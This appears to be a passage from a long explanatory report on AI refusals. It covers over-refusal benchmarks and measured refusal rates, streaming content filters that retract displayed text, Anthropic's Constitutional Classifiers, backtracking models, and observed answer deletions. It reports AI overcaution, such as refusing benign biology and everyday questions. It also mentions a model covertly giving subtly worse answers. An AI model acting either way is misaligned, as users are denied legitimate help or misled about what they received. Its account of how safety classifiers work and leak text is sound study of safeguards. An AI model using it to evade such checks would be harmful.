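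But explanations, even bad ones, let people correct mistakes. The person who wanted to detect a bomb could see from Claude's reply that it had misunderstood, and could say so. "I can't help with that" would have left them wondering whether the subject was forbidden, the spelling had confused the model or the service was down.

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), a study of how such denials affect people, starts from the observation that a model may fail to fulfil a request because it lacks the ability or because a policy forbids it. The user's next step depends on which reason applies. If the model can't open a file, the user can paste in the text, but if a policy forbids the task, that won't help and the user should go elsewhere.

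OpenAI divides its rules into hard limits, which no user can change, and defaults, which users can override by asking. The Spec discourages abuse, for example, but the model should generally comply if a user asks it to insult them for fun. Users who run into a rule need to know whether they can change it.

Explaining refusals also makes it easier to hold developers to account. OpenAI argues, rightly, that a public specification helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature. But they also need some indication of which rule a refusal was based on. Without it, a user who gets an unreasonable refusal can't tell whether to complain about the policy or about how the model applied it.

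Most of this disagreement depends on how specific the reason is. OpenAI already publishes its main rules, so a poisoner learns almost nothing new from a reply that names the general rule, such as "I don't give instructions for making toxic compounds", while the student learns quite a lot. Identifying the exact phrase or level of detail that led to the refusal would help the poisoner more and the student only a little. For most subjects, a developer can therefore provide most of the benefit of explanations with little loss of security. Weapons and serious cyberattacks are the most likely exceptions, because even a small hint could matter there and people seeking that help are more persistent.

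The security argument would also justify more than its supporters usually want. A bad actor can still tell from a vague refusal that the attempt failed. If the goal is to deny them information, the most effective method is to give a subtly worse answer without saying so, as Fable 5 did. Honest users then have to wonder whether a weak answer reflects the model's limits or somebody's decision. Anthropic's constitution forbids Claude to do this but doesn't require it to give reasons for refusing, and that seems right. The heir doesn't need to know why an assistant won't discuss forcing a safe, as long as they know to call a locksmith.

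## How often do assistants refuse requests they should answer?

Most questions that merely sound alarming deserve an answer. In tests from 2026, individual assistants refused anywhere from none to more than 90% of harmless requests. The results vary with the model, the requests that testers choose and the rules they use to count a refusal.

### Harmless prompts and their harmful twins

The usual method goes back to *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), which contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Some use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"). Others concern violence in video games, sensitive history or the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these, so *XSTest* also includes 200 harmful questions, made by changing a few words in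 the harmless ones. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, became "kill a person".

Meta's Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It also refused every harmful question at least partly. Mistral 7B refused fewer than 2% of the harmless questions but fully answered 64% of the harmful ones. GPT-4 did best, and most of its mistakes concerned fictional characters' privacy. Röttger and colleagues think the models were reacting to individual words. But Llama 2 often refused questions even after identifying them as being about a game. This fits the later finding that a model can classify a request as harmless and still refuse it.

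Newer models soon answered nearly all 250 questions, so Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) automated the writing of questions for *OR-Bench*. A model with few safety restrictions produced harmful requests and rewrote each one into five that sounded risky but weren't. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts. Judging by the voters' error rates, up to about 2% of them may be harmful, so a model that refuses 1% of the set could be right to refuse every one of those prompts.

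Cui and colleagues also picked out about 1,000 hard prompts that several leading models had refused. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full set and 99.8% of the hard one. The hard-set figure is a poor guide to how often Claude 2.1 refuses in ordinary use, because the researchers chose those prompts for having been refused. They recommend the full set as the better guide. Across the 32 models they tested, those that refused a larger share of harmful prompts also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical).

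### Deciding what counts as a refusal

The cheapest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot". This goes wrong when GPT-4 begins its advice on disposing of a dead hamster with "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and it misses refusals in unfamiliar words. A judge model, which reads each reply and classifies it, copes better with wording but makes other mistakes. Röttger and colleagues compared both methods with their own labels on the harmless questions:

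| Model | Labelled by hand (full + partial) | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge (full + partial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% + 21.6% | 48.4% | 30.4% + 5.6% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% + 15.6% | 26.8% | 12.4% + 3.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% + 2% | 13.2% | 6.4% + 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% + 0.8% | 1.6% | 0% + 0% |

All three methods rank the models in the same order, so a crude count can show which model refuses more, but it is much less reliable for measuring how often each model refuses. The judge missed most partial refusals, and it declined to classify 11 of Mistral's answers to harmful questions because their content was too unsafe.

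Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used two judges from companies other than the one whose model was being tested, and counted a refusal only when both agreed. This guards against one judge's quirks, but adding judges can't settle whether a partial answer counts as a refusal. In 2023, *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* sorted more than 2,000 ChatGPT replies by hand into eight kinds, then had to reduce those to "complied" or "refused".

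If a user asks about smashing a piñata and the assistant only suggests decorating it instead, XSTest's rules count the reply as a full refusal. The rubric in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) doesn't count a lecture as a refusal, or a safer alternative offered without an explicit "no". The two rules therefore classify safe completions differently. A developer that replaced blunt refusals with vague, general answers could report a large drop in refusals under the second rule, even though users got hardly any more help.

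The choice of judge model can greatly change how many refusals a study counts. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used one judge model to label GPT-4o mini's first replies to risky-looking messages in a public log and counted 978 refusals. With a different judge model, the count was 339.

Models also refuse inconsistently. Ten conversations in Kireyev's data open with the same request for a cartoon episode in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog, and GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick refused in 29.8% of conversations that asked directly for its opinion, but it refused all three simulated users who raised the same topic on 7.9% of topics.

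### Rates for recent models

Developers report their own results in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports separate scores for harmful and harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.1 replied safely to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for the previous model. On harmless requests about sensitive subjects, Anthropic reported refusal rates of 0.13% for Opus 4.1, 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23% for Opus 4.5.

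Anthropic's 2026 system cards report similar results. Anthropic puts Opus 5's over-refusal rate among the lowest of any recent model and calls Fable 5's "very low" on its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Sonnet 5 is a partial exception. On coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that it refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts over GPT-5.6 Sol. If so, the trade-off that Cui and colleagues measured isn't inevitable, though OpenAI was again evaluating its own model.

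Outside researchers have found low rates too. *HealMed* (2026) put open-ended medical questions to four models in nine languages and collected 3,600 replies from each. It counted only explicit refusals with no useful content. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06% (two replies), o4-mini 0.03% (one reply) and Gemini 3 Flash never. Jordan ran prompts from ten public test sets through six models in August 2026 and found that models now answer almost everything in the older over-refusal sets.

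Refusals can be far more common in biology research. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at benign biology prompts. There were only 12 of these prompts, each tried five times, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. Across the whole set, which also includes riskier prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6% of attempts, but Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6% and DeepSeek R1 refused none.

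Anthropic may have meant its models to be this cautious about biology, so these refusals may not be mistakes under its own rules, but a researcher with a harmless question still doesn't get an answer.

A system card's refusal rate for a model can also leave out blocks by separate classifiers, which could stop far more requests than a model that very rarely refuses. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* describes a user whose session was blocked after the single word "hello!", but the site is obscure and the figure in its headline needs better confirmation.

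### Why the rates can't be compared

HealMed's 0.06% refusal rate for GPT models and RefusalBench's 91.7% for Claude can't be compared directly, because the two studies asked about different subjects and counted refusals by different rules. Even with the same questions and rules, the context around a prompt can change the result.

The system prompt greatly affects how often a model refuses. Removing Llama 2's original system prompt cut its full and partial refusals of harmless XSTest questions from about 60% to 30%. When Cui and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo to be helpful and safe, its refusal rate rose by about 35 percentage points on harmful prompts and 55 points on harmless ones. The same instruction worked better on Mistral Large, whose refusal rate rose by 20 points on harmful prompts and only 10 on harmless ones.

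The wording around a request also affects how often assistants refuse it. Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the RefusalBench prompts in their basic form and 86.7% in one of four alternative framings, so a ranking based on either version alone would be misleading.

Most tests send one prompt in a fresh conversation, whereas people usually chat for a while. Jordan asked nine models for opinions about institutions, such as which organisation of a certain kind deserved some criticism. All nine were less likely to give the opinion if they had first answered a harmless factual question on the same topic, by about 18 points on average. These requests were unusual, so the size of the effect may differ for other requests.

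Testers mostly use an API, while most people use an app, and the two can give different results. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Gemini's app returned errors in place of answers far more often than its API did, because of the app's safety filters. Claude can refuse more often through its API, where automatic switching to a second model is off by default, so a tester may record a refusal that an app user would not have seen.

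### Refusals in real conversations

Logs of real conversations avoid the problem of artificial prompts, and Kireyev used two public collections of them. WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to have their conversations released, and LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where people try different models.

In ordinary WildChat traffic from 2024 and 2025, refusals made up 4.2% of GPT-4o's replies, 5.7% of GPT-4o mini's and 1.9% of GPT-4.1 mini's. For the older models on the LMSYS site, from 2023, the share ranged from 6.3% for Vicuna 33B to 21.8% for Llama 2 13B. These figures include warranted refusals, so the over-refusal rates are lower, probably much lower, since both sites attract enthusiasts who like to test a model's limits. The figures cover only English. The judge also labelled 11.8% of replies from a Llama model with no safety training as refusals, which suggests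 the label covers more than safety refusals.

Assistants refuse more often when a message looks riskier to an automated moderation tool. Of the first messages in the riskiest tenth, the original GPT-4 refused 11% and a later GPT-4 Turbo refused 42%. One fixed version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of risky-looking messages in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. Kireyev's analysis suggests that the rate rose because the mix of prompts changed.

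Many refusals in the logs have nothing to do with danger. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined 450 WildChat programming conversations in which users seemed to expect something the tool might not do, such as run code or produce an image. The model refused at least once in 138 of them (31%), and in 63% of those where the user wanted something other than text. The researchers selected conversations with these expectations, so 31% isn't a general refusal rate for programming. Some of the reasons the model gave for refusing were wrong.

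### Who gets refused

Over-refusal varies by language, but the pattern differs between models. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) found that Llama 2 models refused more harmless prompts in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French. In HealMed, GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, which together account for 14 of its 16 refusals. The newer models refused almost no questions in any language. The Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refuse most often in Russian, and *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* suggests that their makers may have tailored them to a domestic audience.

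Assistants tend to refuse too few harmful requests in less common languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful prompts in English and in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused all of them in English but only 7% in Somali. Gemma 2 9B, the most consistent of the four, refused 100% in English and 60% in Somali. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports the same pattern more widely and finds that the models' activations still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in all 23 languages it tested. The failure seems to occur between recognising harm and acting on it, as it did when models wrongly refused English prompts in Zhao's experiments.

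Whether a model refuses can also depend on which group the prompt names. With a safety-minded system prompt, Mistral 7B refused to justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people but complied with nearly identical requests about trans or disabled people. This result comes from one small model from 2023, and its error was answering requests it should have refused.

### Why most alarms can be false

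A safety classifier can be right almost every time and still be wrong in most of the cases where it raises an alarm. The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, 10,000 requests then divide like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.95 | 10 |
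| Let through | 0.05 | 9,989 |

The share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.95} \approx 91\%$$

or about 10 in every 11. Catching more of the harmful requests barely helps, because even a perfect catch rate leaves 10 false alarms for each real one. To make half the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the error rate on harmless requests to about a tenth of what it was, roughly 0.01%.

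The paired test sets don't show this. If half of the 10,000 requests were harmful, the same classifier would look very accurate, with 4,750 correct alarms and 5 false ones.

On a service with 100 million requests a day, this classifier would block about 100,000 harmless requests and miss 500 harmful ones. A person who sent 20 requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 50 days, which most people would tolerate. But false blocks cluster by subject. If they all concerned biology, and biology made up 1% of requests, one in ten biology requests would be blocked. The overall error rate would still be tiny, even if biologists found the product useless.

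A second check reduces false alarms, which is one reason to run two classifiers in sequence, as GPT-5 does for biology. If the second classifier clears 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real ones, about 10 false alarms remain for every 9 real ones. However, the system now catches 90% of harmful requests instead of 95%.

The same arithmetic applies to any strict filter for rare dangers, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for a narrow set of such subjects. It is also a good reason not to punish anyone for a single alarm, because if a developer suspended accounts automatically, ten of every eleven people suspended in this example would be innocent.

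### How much over-refusal is acceptable?

In the example, the filter wrongly blocks about ten and a half requests for each harmful one it catches. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on what the filter is meant to block. It would not be acceptable for a filter meant to block rude jokes.

Röttger and colleagues, who built a test to expose over-refusal, argue that it makes a model less useful but doesn't obviously cause harm in itself, so it is reasonable to accept some if the model becomes significantly safer in return. This argument is strong when the requests concern weapons that could kill thousands. If ten students have to look something up elsewhere, they lose a few minutes each, and even a very small chance of preventing an attack could outweigh that.

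People who object to over-refusal can reply that blocking a request doesn't necessarily prevent an attack, since most people who type something alarming would never act on it and a determined attacker may find the information elsewhere. Wrongful refusals, however, are certain and happen every day. They also affect people who work on the subject, including those who develop vaccines or repair security holes, so over-refusal can do harm by slowing down the defence. Refusals may also drive users away. For about half of the models that Kireyev could measure precisely, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and some of those users may go to a product with weaker safeguards. Chinese regulators also treat excessive refusal as a defect, and their standard limits how many acceptable questions a chatbot may decline.

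Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different requests. The case for strictness holds only when the potential harm is enormous, so it doesn't justify refusing to explain how to beat a friend at checkers, as Llama 2 once did on ethical grounds. For the few subjects where it does hold, developers can still limit the harm of each false alarm. A chemistry student whose question goes to a weaker model loses far less than one who gets an error message.

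## How can text already on the screen be taken back?

A filter can only check text that the model has already written, and streaming puts that text on the screen straight away. Developers can hold each piece of text until a filter has checked it, but this slows the answer down. If they show the text first, users may see something that the filter then rejects, and developers have to decide whether the app should delete it.

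### Holding text or showing it

Microsoft lets customers of its Azure cloud service choose between two filtering modes. In the default mode, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the service collects a chunk of the answer, filters it and releases it if it passes. If the chunk fails, the app gets an error instead. The user sees the answer in bursts, which some developers take for a fault. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, passes on the advice to switch to the other mode, the asynchronous filter.

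In asynchronous mode, the app receives each token immediately while the filter checks the text in parallel. If the filter finds a violation, the service sends a signal and stops the stream. Microsoft guarantees this signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and says the delay comes in steps of up to that size.

Suppose a model writes 300 characters a second. If the signal comes a full 1,000 characters late, the start of the offending passage has been visible for

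$$\frac{1000\ \text{characters}}{300\ \text{characters per second}} \approx 3.3\ \text{seconds}$$

Somebody who reads 240 words a minute gets through about 13 words in that time, although roughly 170 are on the screen by the end. With a slower model that writes 100 characters a second, the passage is visible for ten seconds, long enough to read 40 words. These figures apply only if the app deletes the text as soon as the signal arrives. Otherwise, the user can read all of it.

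In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model starts to supply them. The filter checks a stretch of about 990 characters, close to the limit, and finds no hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. It then identifies the text as protected material and ends the stream, but the app has already received the whole stretch. Microsoft warns that its promise to protect customers against copyright claims may not cover text that the filter flags this late.

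When Microsoft introduced the asynchronous filter, only approved customers could use it, because some harmful text might get through (Zarfati, 2023, *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*). By April 2026, Microsoft's *Content streaming* listed it as open to everyone. Microsoft still recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and suggests the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal tools and writing assistants. It tells developers who choose asynchronous filtering to remove text that their apps have already displayed, so when an answer vanishes, the app may be following those instructions.

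Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from various companies, offers much the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock scans one or more chunks of text before sending them to the user. In asynchronous mode, it sends text immediately and blocks later chunks once the filter finds something inappropriate. On its own, this stops the answer partway but leaves the earlier text on the screen. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, presumably because the user may already have received it.

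Holding text back until it has been checked need not add much delay. *SentGuard* (2026) tested a classifier that took 36 milliseconds per check, on answers of 16 chunks with about ten tokens each. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds in total. Running each check while the model wrote the next chunk removed almost all of that delay, provided the model needed more than 36 milliseconds to write ten tokens. An app could show only checked text by keeping its display one chunk behind the model, and few users would notice. A larger classifier would take longer, but for a small one the case for showing unchecked text looks fairly weak.

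Even if the service holds text until the filter has checked it, the user can be left with part of an answer. If three chunks pass and the fourth is blocked, the user has already read the first three. Holding text also doesn't help when the filter fails. According to the 2024 version of Microsoft's documentation, if the filter is down or too slow, the service completes the request without it and puts an error message in the response, which the app has to check for.

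### What Anthropic's API leaves to the developer

When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops a streamed answer, the stream ends with the same stop reason as any other block, "refusal", and text already sent may remain. Input that fails a validation or copyright check produces an error code instead, according to Anthropic.

The developer must then remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or clear the history. Otherwise the refusals continue, probably because an app sends the earlier conversation with each new message, so the classifier would process the same material again. Anthropic's sample code clears the entire history. In an app built that way, the user would lose the whole conversation after one flagged question.

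The app also has to tell the user about the refusal. Anthropic advises developers to write their own refusal notices, but the current API helps more than the older version did by returning a category and an explanation, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Either can be missing, so an app still needs its own fallback notice.

Of the five categories, two cover cyberattacks and biological harm, one covers attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and a general one covers the rest of Anthropic's usage policy. The fifth covers help with developing competing AI models, which Anthropic restricts under its commercial terms. An API "refusal" therefore doesn't always mean that anyone considered the request dangerous.

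If the developer has switched on the default fallback, the API sends the request to the model Anthropic recommends for the refusal's category. If there is none, the refusal stands. Developers can instead list up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order. The API switches models only after a classifier's block, not when a server is overloaded. If the fallback model is overloaded, the user gets the original refusal, so an app can appear stricter at busy times even though the rules haven't changed.

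When the fallback model takes over partway through a streamed answer, the text already on the screen stays valid. The API names the first model at the start of the stream and marks the point where the second takes over. An app that reads only the opening label would credit the whole answer to the first model. The second model receives the visible text of the partial answer but not the first model's hidden reasoning, so it has to finish the explanation without access to any plan that reasoning contained.

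Customers who use Claude through Bedrock can do something similar themselves. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* describes a discount for retrying a refused request with a second model within five minutes. The customer can ask that model to start again or give it the interrupted text to continue.

Giving the partial text to another model to finish seems to conflict with Anthropic's advice to discard it after a refusal. One possible explanation is that a classifier may stop an answer because it is heading toward harmful content, before it contains any, so the partial text would not be dangerous. Anthropic charges customers for text it has already streamed, whether or not the app keeps it.

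### Judging half an answer

Many moderation models are trained on complete answers but have to judge fragments, which makes them less accurate. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) address this in *From Judgment to Interference* with FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 prompts and responses with detailed annotations. They use it to train a streaming content monitor that learns from labels for both whole answers and individual tokens.

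The difficulty is deciding which token gets the first bad label. An answer about poisons may begin with several blameless sentences. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes an automatic method:

1. Take an answer that is harmful as a whole and cut it off after a given token.
2. Have several language models continue it from there, and classify the results. The token becomes a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or "controversial", meaning that their safety depends on context or policy.
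3. Ask another model whether the text up to that point is already unsafe, without guessing what comes next. This guards against models that would have written something harmful from almost any beginning.
4. The first token that passes both tests marks the start of the harmful part. Every token after it gets the same label as the answer.

Qwen3Guard comes in a streaming version, which labels each token as it appears, and a version that reads the whole text. On English prompts, the largest streaming model had an average F1 score of 88.3, against 90.0 for the whole-text version. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that a classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and 100 is perfect.) The gap is small, but it was measured on users' messages, which are complete when the classifier reads them, so it is weak evidence of how well the streaming version judges an unfinished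 answer. The averages also use whichever of two strictness settings did better on each test, and a developer can't choose settings that way without labelled traffic.

Training a streaming classifier may not require labels for every token. *Kelp* (2025) presents one trained only on labels for whole responses, and reports that it beat Qwen3Guard's streaming version on most datasets. The comparison deserves some caution because Kelp's developers ran it themselves, just after Qwen3Guard came out.

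A streaming classifier also has many chances to be wrong about the same answer. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compares such classifiers under the rule that a single alarm at any point marks the whole answer as unsafe, which is how a product that stops at the first alarm would treat it. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000, and its errors are independent. The chance that it stops a harmless answer of 500 tokens is

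$$1 - 0.9999^{500} \approx 4.9\%$$

Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the real figure would be lower, but a classifier that performs very well on individual tokens can still interrupt many good answers.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for this kind of system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The system starts from a list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution (a different document from the one that sets out Claude's values). For example, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the list to write training examples for two classifiers. One reads the user's message. The other reads the answer and estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If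 the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the stream.

In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14% for the same model without them. On Claude's real traffic, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

An earlier version had a fault that matters for any service that streams its answers. After the classifier flagged an answer, the surrounding software kept delivering text, up to 128 tokens of it. That is perhaps 500 characters, or half of Microsoft's window. As a result, one tester seemed to have defeated the system even though the classifier had worked.

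In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make the system more accurate with less computation. Their classifier reads the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless on its own. They also added a probe, a simple calculation on the activations the main model has already produced. For a mid-sized open model, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe monitors every answer. When its score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system uses both scores to decide.

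| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for question and answer | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

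The cost saving is the most convincing result here. If the first system still added about 24% to the cost of running a model, the last would add less than 1%. The security improvement is less certain because the last three rows are based on two, five and one discovered weaknesses, respectively.

Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% under the older design to 0.05%, by Cunningham and colleagues' own measurements. The drop looks larger when they compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. The 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000, comes from a month in which the system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, so fewer than one in a hundred of those exchanges ended as a refusal. None of these rates separates false alarms from correct ones, and when a danger is rare, most alarms could be false.

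The researchers train the probe on an average over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't end an answer, though slightly more text may reach the screen before the score rises. When two answers share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score for that opening towards 50%. Their method gives very little weight to tokens that the probe already scores as harmless, so the score can stay low during the opening and rise when the content changes.

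### Models that discard their own text

A model can also catch its own bad answer halfway, without a separate classifier. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token when their answer has become unsafe, and then to begin again. The model can still only add text to the end, so software removes everything up to the token before the user gets the answer. In one example, the model responds to a request for a violent manifesto with "Sure," then resets and asks the user to explain what they want in a non-violent way.

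In the first of two training stages, the model sees the unsafe beginning of an answer and learns to follow it with the reset token and a safe reply. After this stage alone, Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of the safety prompts. In the second stage, the model learns from pairs of answers to prefer a reset after an unsafe beginning and no reset after a safe one. After both stages, Llama 3 8B reset on 49.9% of the prompts, and 1.5% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary model trained on the same requests. For the smaller Gemma 2 2B, unsafe answers fell from 10.6% to 6.1%.

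These tests used the most probable token at each step. When the researchers instead sampled at random from the likely tokens, the rate of unsafe answers rose to 14.4% for the ordinary Llama, but only to 2.8% for the one that could reset. A single unlucky word can start an answer badly, and the ordinary model can't discard it and start again.

But the model resets on half the prompts, while an ordinary model answers about one in twenty unsafely, so it must often discard acceptable text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these false alarms. On the safety prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first text they could keep, and the system produced about 12% less usable text in the same time. Making resets slightly less likely removed most of the delay and lost output and kept a similar level of safety. In tests unrelated to safety, the models almost never reset.

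Backtracking moves the detector inside the model, but the app must still either hold the answer back or stream text that it may have to delete. No text is final while the model can still reset. A short delay would easily hide an early reset like the one after "Sure," but not a reset on the third page.

Later versions are designed to discard less text. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that abandoning pages of text over one toxic phrase is wasteful, and proposes BSAFE, a method in which the model returns to any earlier point and replaces only the offending part. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026), the model writes one token that names the kind of violation and another that gives the distance to go back, so it doesn't have to repeat the bad passage to identify it. The same paper reports that a model trained on BSAFE's kind of data did significantly worse on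 a general test than one with standard training. If a chat app streamed answers from a model that backtracks, a user might see a sentence disappear and a different one take its place.

### What deletion removes

An answer can exist in at least four places by the time an app deletes it, and the deletion may affect only one of them.

| Where the text is | What determines whether it goes | After a block |
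|---|---|---|
| The display | The app's interface | A mid-answer stop leaves the text, and a retraction removes it |
| The saved conversation | The company that runs the app | It may hold the full answer, the fragment or only the notice |
| The context for the model's next reply | The software that assembles the next request | The app may drop the whole turn or keep the partial answer |
| The provider's logs | The provider's own policies | Usage records can remain after the answer has gone |

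If the app clears an answer from the display but not from the context, the user might ask why it vanished, while the model still has the complete answer and no sign that it was removed. The reverse is just as confusing. After a mid-answer stop, an app that follows Anthropic's instructions removes the refused turn from the context but may leave the fragment on the screen. If the user then types "go on", the model has nothing to continue. Something similar may explain why DeepSeek went back to an earlier question when a user asked "Are you sure?" after a deletion.

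After a switch to a fallback model, Anthropic tells developers to keep the visible text from before the switch when they send the conversation back for the next turn, but to drop the first model's hidden reasoning. A backtracking model keeps the discarded text in its context while it writes a replacement within the same reply, though the user never sees that text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keeping it may help the model write a safer replacement.

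The provider's records are the hardest part for a user to find out about. If a classifier blocks an answer partway and the customer isn't streaming, Anthropic leaves the partial text out of the response, but the usage record still lists the attempt and counts its tokens. Microsoft likewise charges for text that the model generated before the filter stopped it. These usage records and charges show that the text was generated, but they don't show whether anyone kept it.

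Anthropic also has to track which conversations have moved to a fallback model so that it can send later messages straight there. It does this by keeping a hash, a short code computed from the conversation, for about an hour. It doesn't store the messages themselves for this purpose, but it may store them for other reasons, such as looking for misuse. The screen looks the same whether or not the provider still has a deleted answer, so a user who wants to know would have to check the provider's data retention policy.

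## Which chatbots have been seen deleting their own answers?

Users and journalists have watched answers disappear in Microsoft's Bing Chat and Copilot and in the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Two political scientists saw Baidu's Ernie Bot erase entire conversations. In most of these cases, the evidence is a screen recording or a witness's account. DeepSeek allows a better test because the company publishes its models, so anyone with enough computing power can run them without its app.

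### Microsoft's Bing Chat and Copilot

In February 2023 Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, published the transcript of a long conversation with Bing Chat, Microsoft's new search chatbot. When he asked what destructive acts it might imagine, it wrote a list that included hacking into computers and spreading propaganda. The list then vanished and a short notice replaced it. The transcript includes the notice but only Roose's description of the deleted list, so nobody else can check the wording. Microsoft's chief technology officer told him that the conversation was part of the learning process, which doesn't explain the deletion.

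Copilot's deletion of its definition of "gyatt" is easier to check because anyone could type the same short question. Windows Report's *Another Copilot bug reported, it retracts responses to inappropriate questions* describes what appears to be the same Reddit post. Its writer tried the Copilot built into Windows 11 and got the same result. Copilot refused other offensive or controversial questions without writing anything first.

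That difference probably reflects how the deletion works. A check on the user's message can catch a crude question, but it will miss "what does gyatt mean?" unless it recognizes the slang. The crude words first appear in the answer, which the user is already reading by then.

Windows Report calls the deletion a bug and quotes no explanation from Microsoft. The deletion may have been deliberate, given Microsoft's instructions to its Azure customers. The site also put its questions to ChatGPT, which answered most of them. In a few cases ChatGPT warned that its answer might violate its content policy, but users could still read the answer, whereas Copilot replaced its answer with an apology.

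### ChatGPT and the name "David Mayer"

In late 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer with an error whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer", though it didn't retract what it had already written. Many users reproduced the error and found a handful of other names that triggered it. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and it fixed the problem.

This is the clearest of these cases. The trigger was simply a name, so users could put it in many kinds of questions and see that the subject made no difference. OpenAI also confirmed that a tool was responsible. Its statement is consistent with *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which infers from earlier research that the ChatGPT website runs both the user's prompt and the model's answer through a separate moderation model.

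### DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek's app became popular around the world in January 2025, and reports of deleted answers followed within days. Tangermann, in *DeepSeek Starts to Explain Tiananmen Square Massacre*, describes a screen recording shared by a Reddit user. In it, someone asks about a famous picture of a man with grocery bags in front of tanks. DeepSeek begins to explain the "Tank Man" photograph from the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but moments later a stock apology replaces the text. Another user said an answer about whether Taiwan is a country disappeared in the same way.

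DeepSeek had at least two stock notices. One suggested talking about something else. The other said the chatbot wasn't sure how to approach "this type of question yet" and offered to chat about maths, coding and logic problems. A user got the second notice after asking about criticisms of the Chinese government, and again after asking a question that named President Xi Jinping.

Journalists soon repeated the test. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, asked R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. Both the app and the website deleted the answer after it began to describe the massacre. When asked about the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region, DeepSeek wrote whole paragraphs about human rights violations before the notice replaced them.

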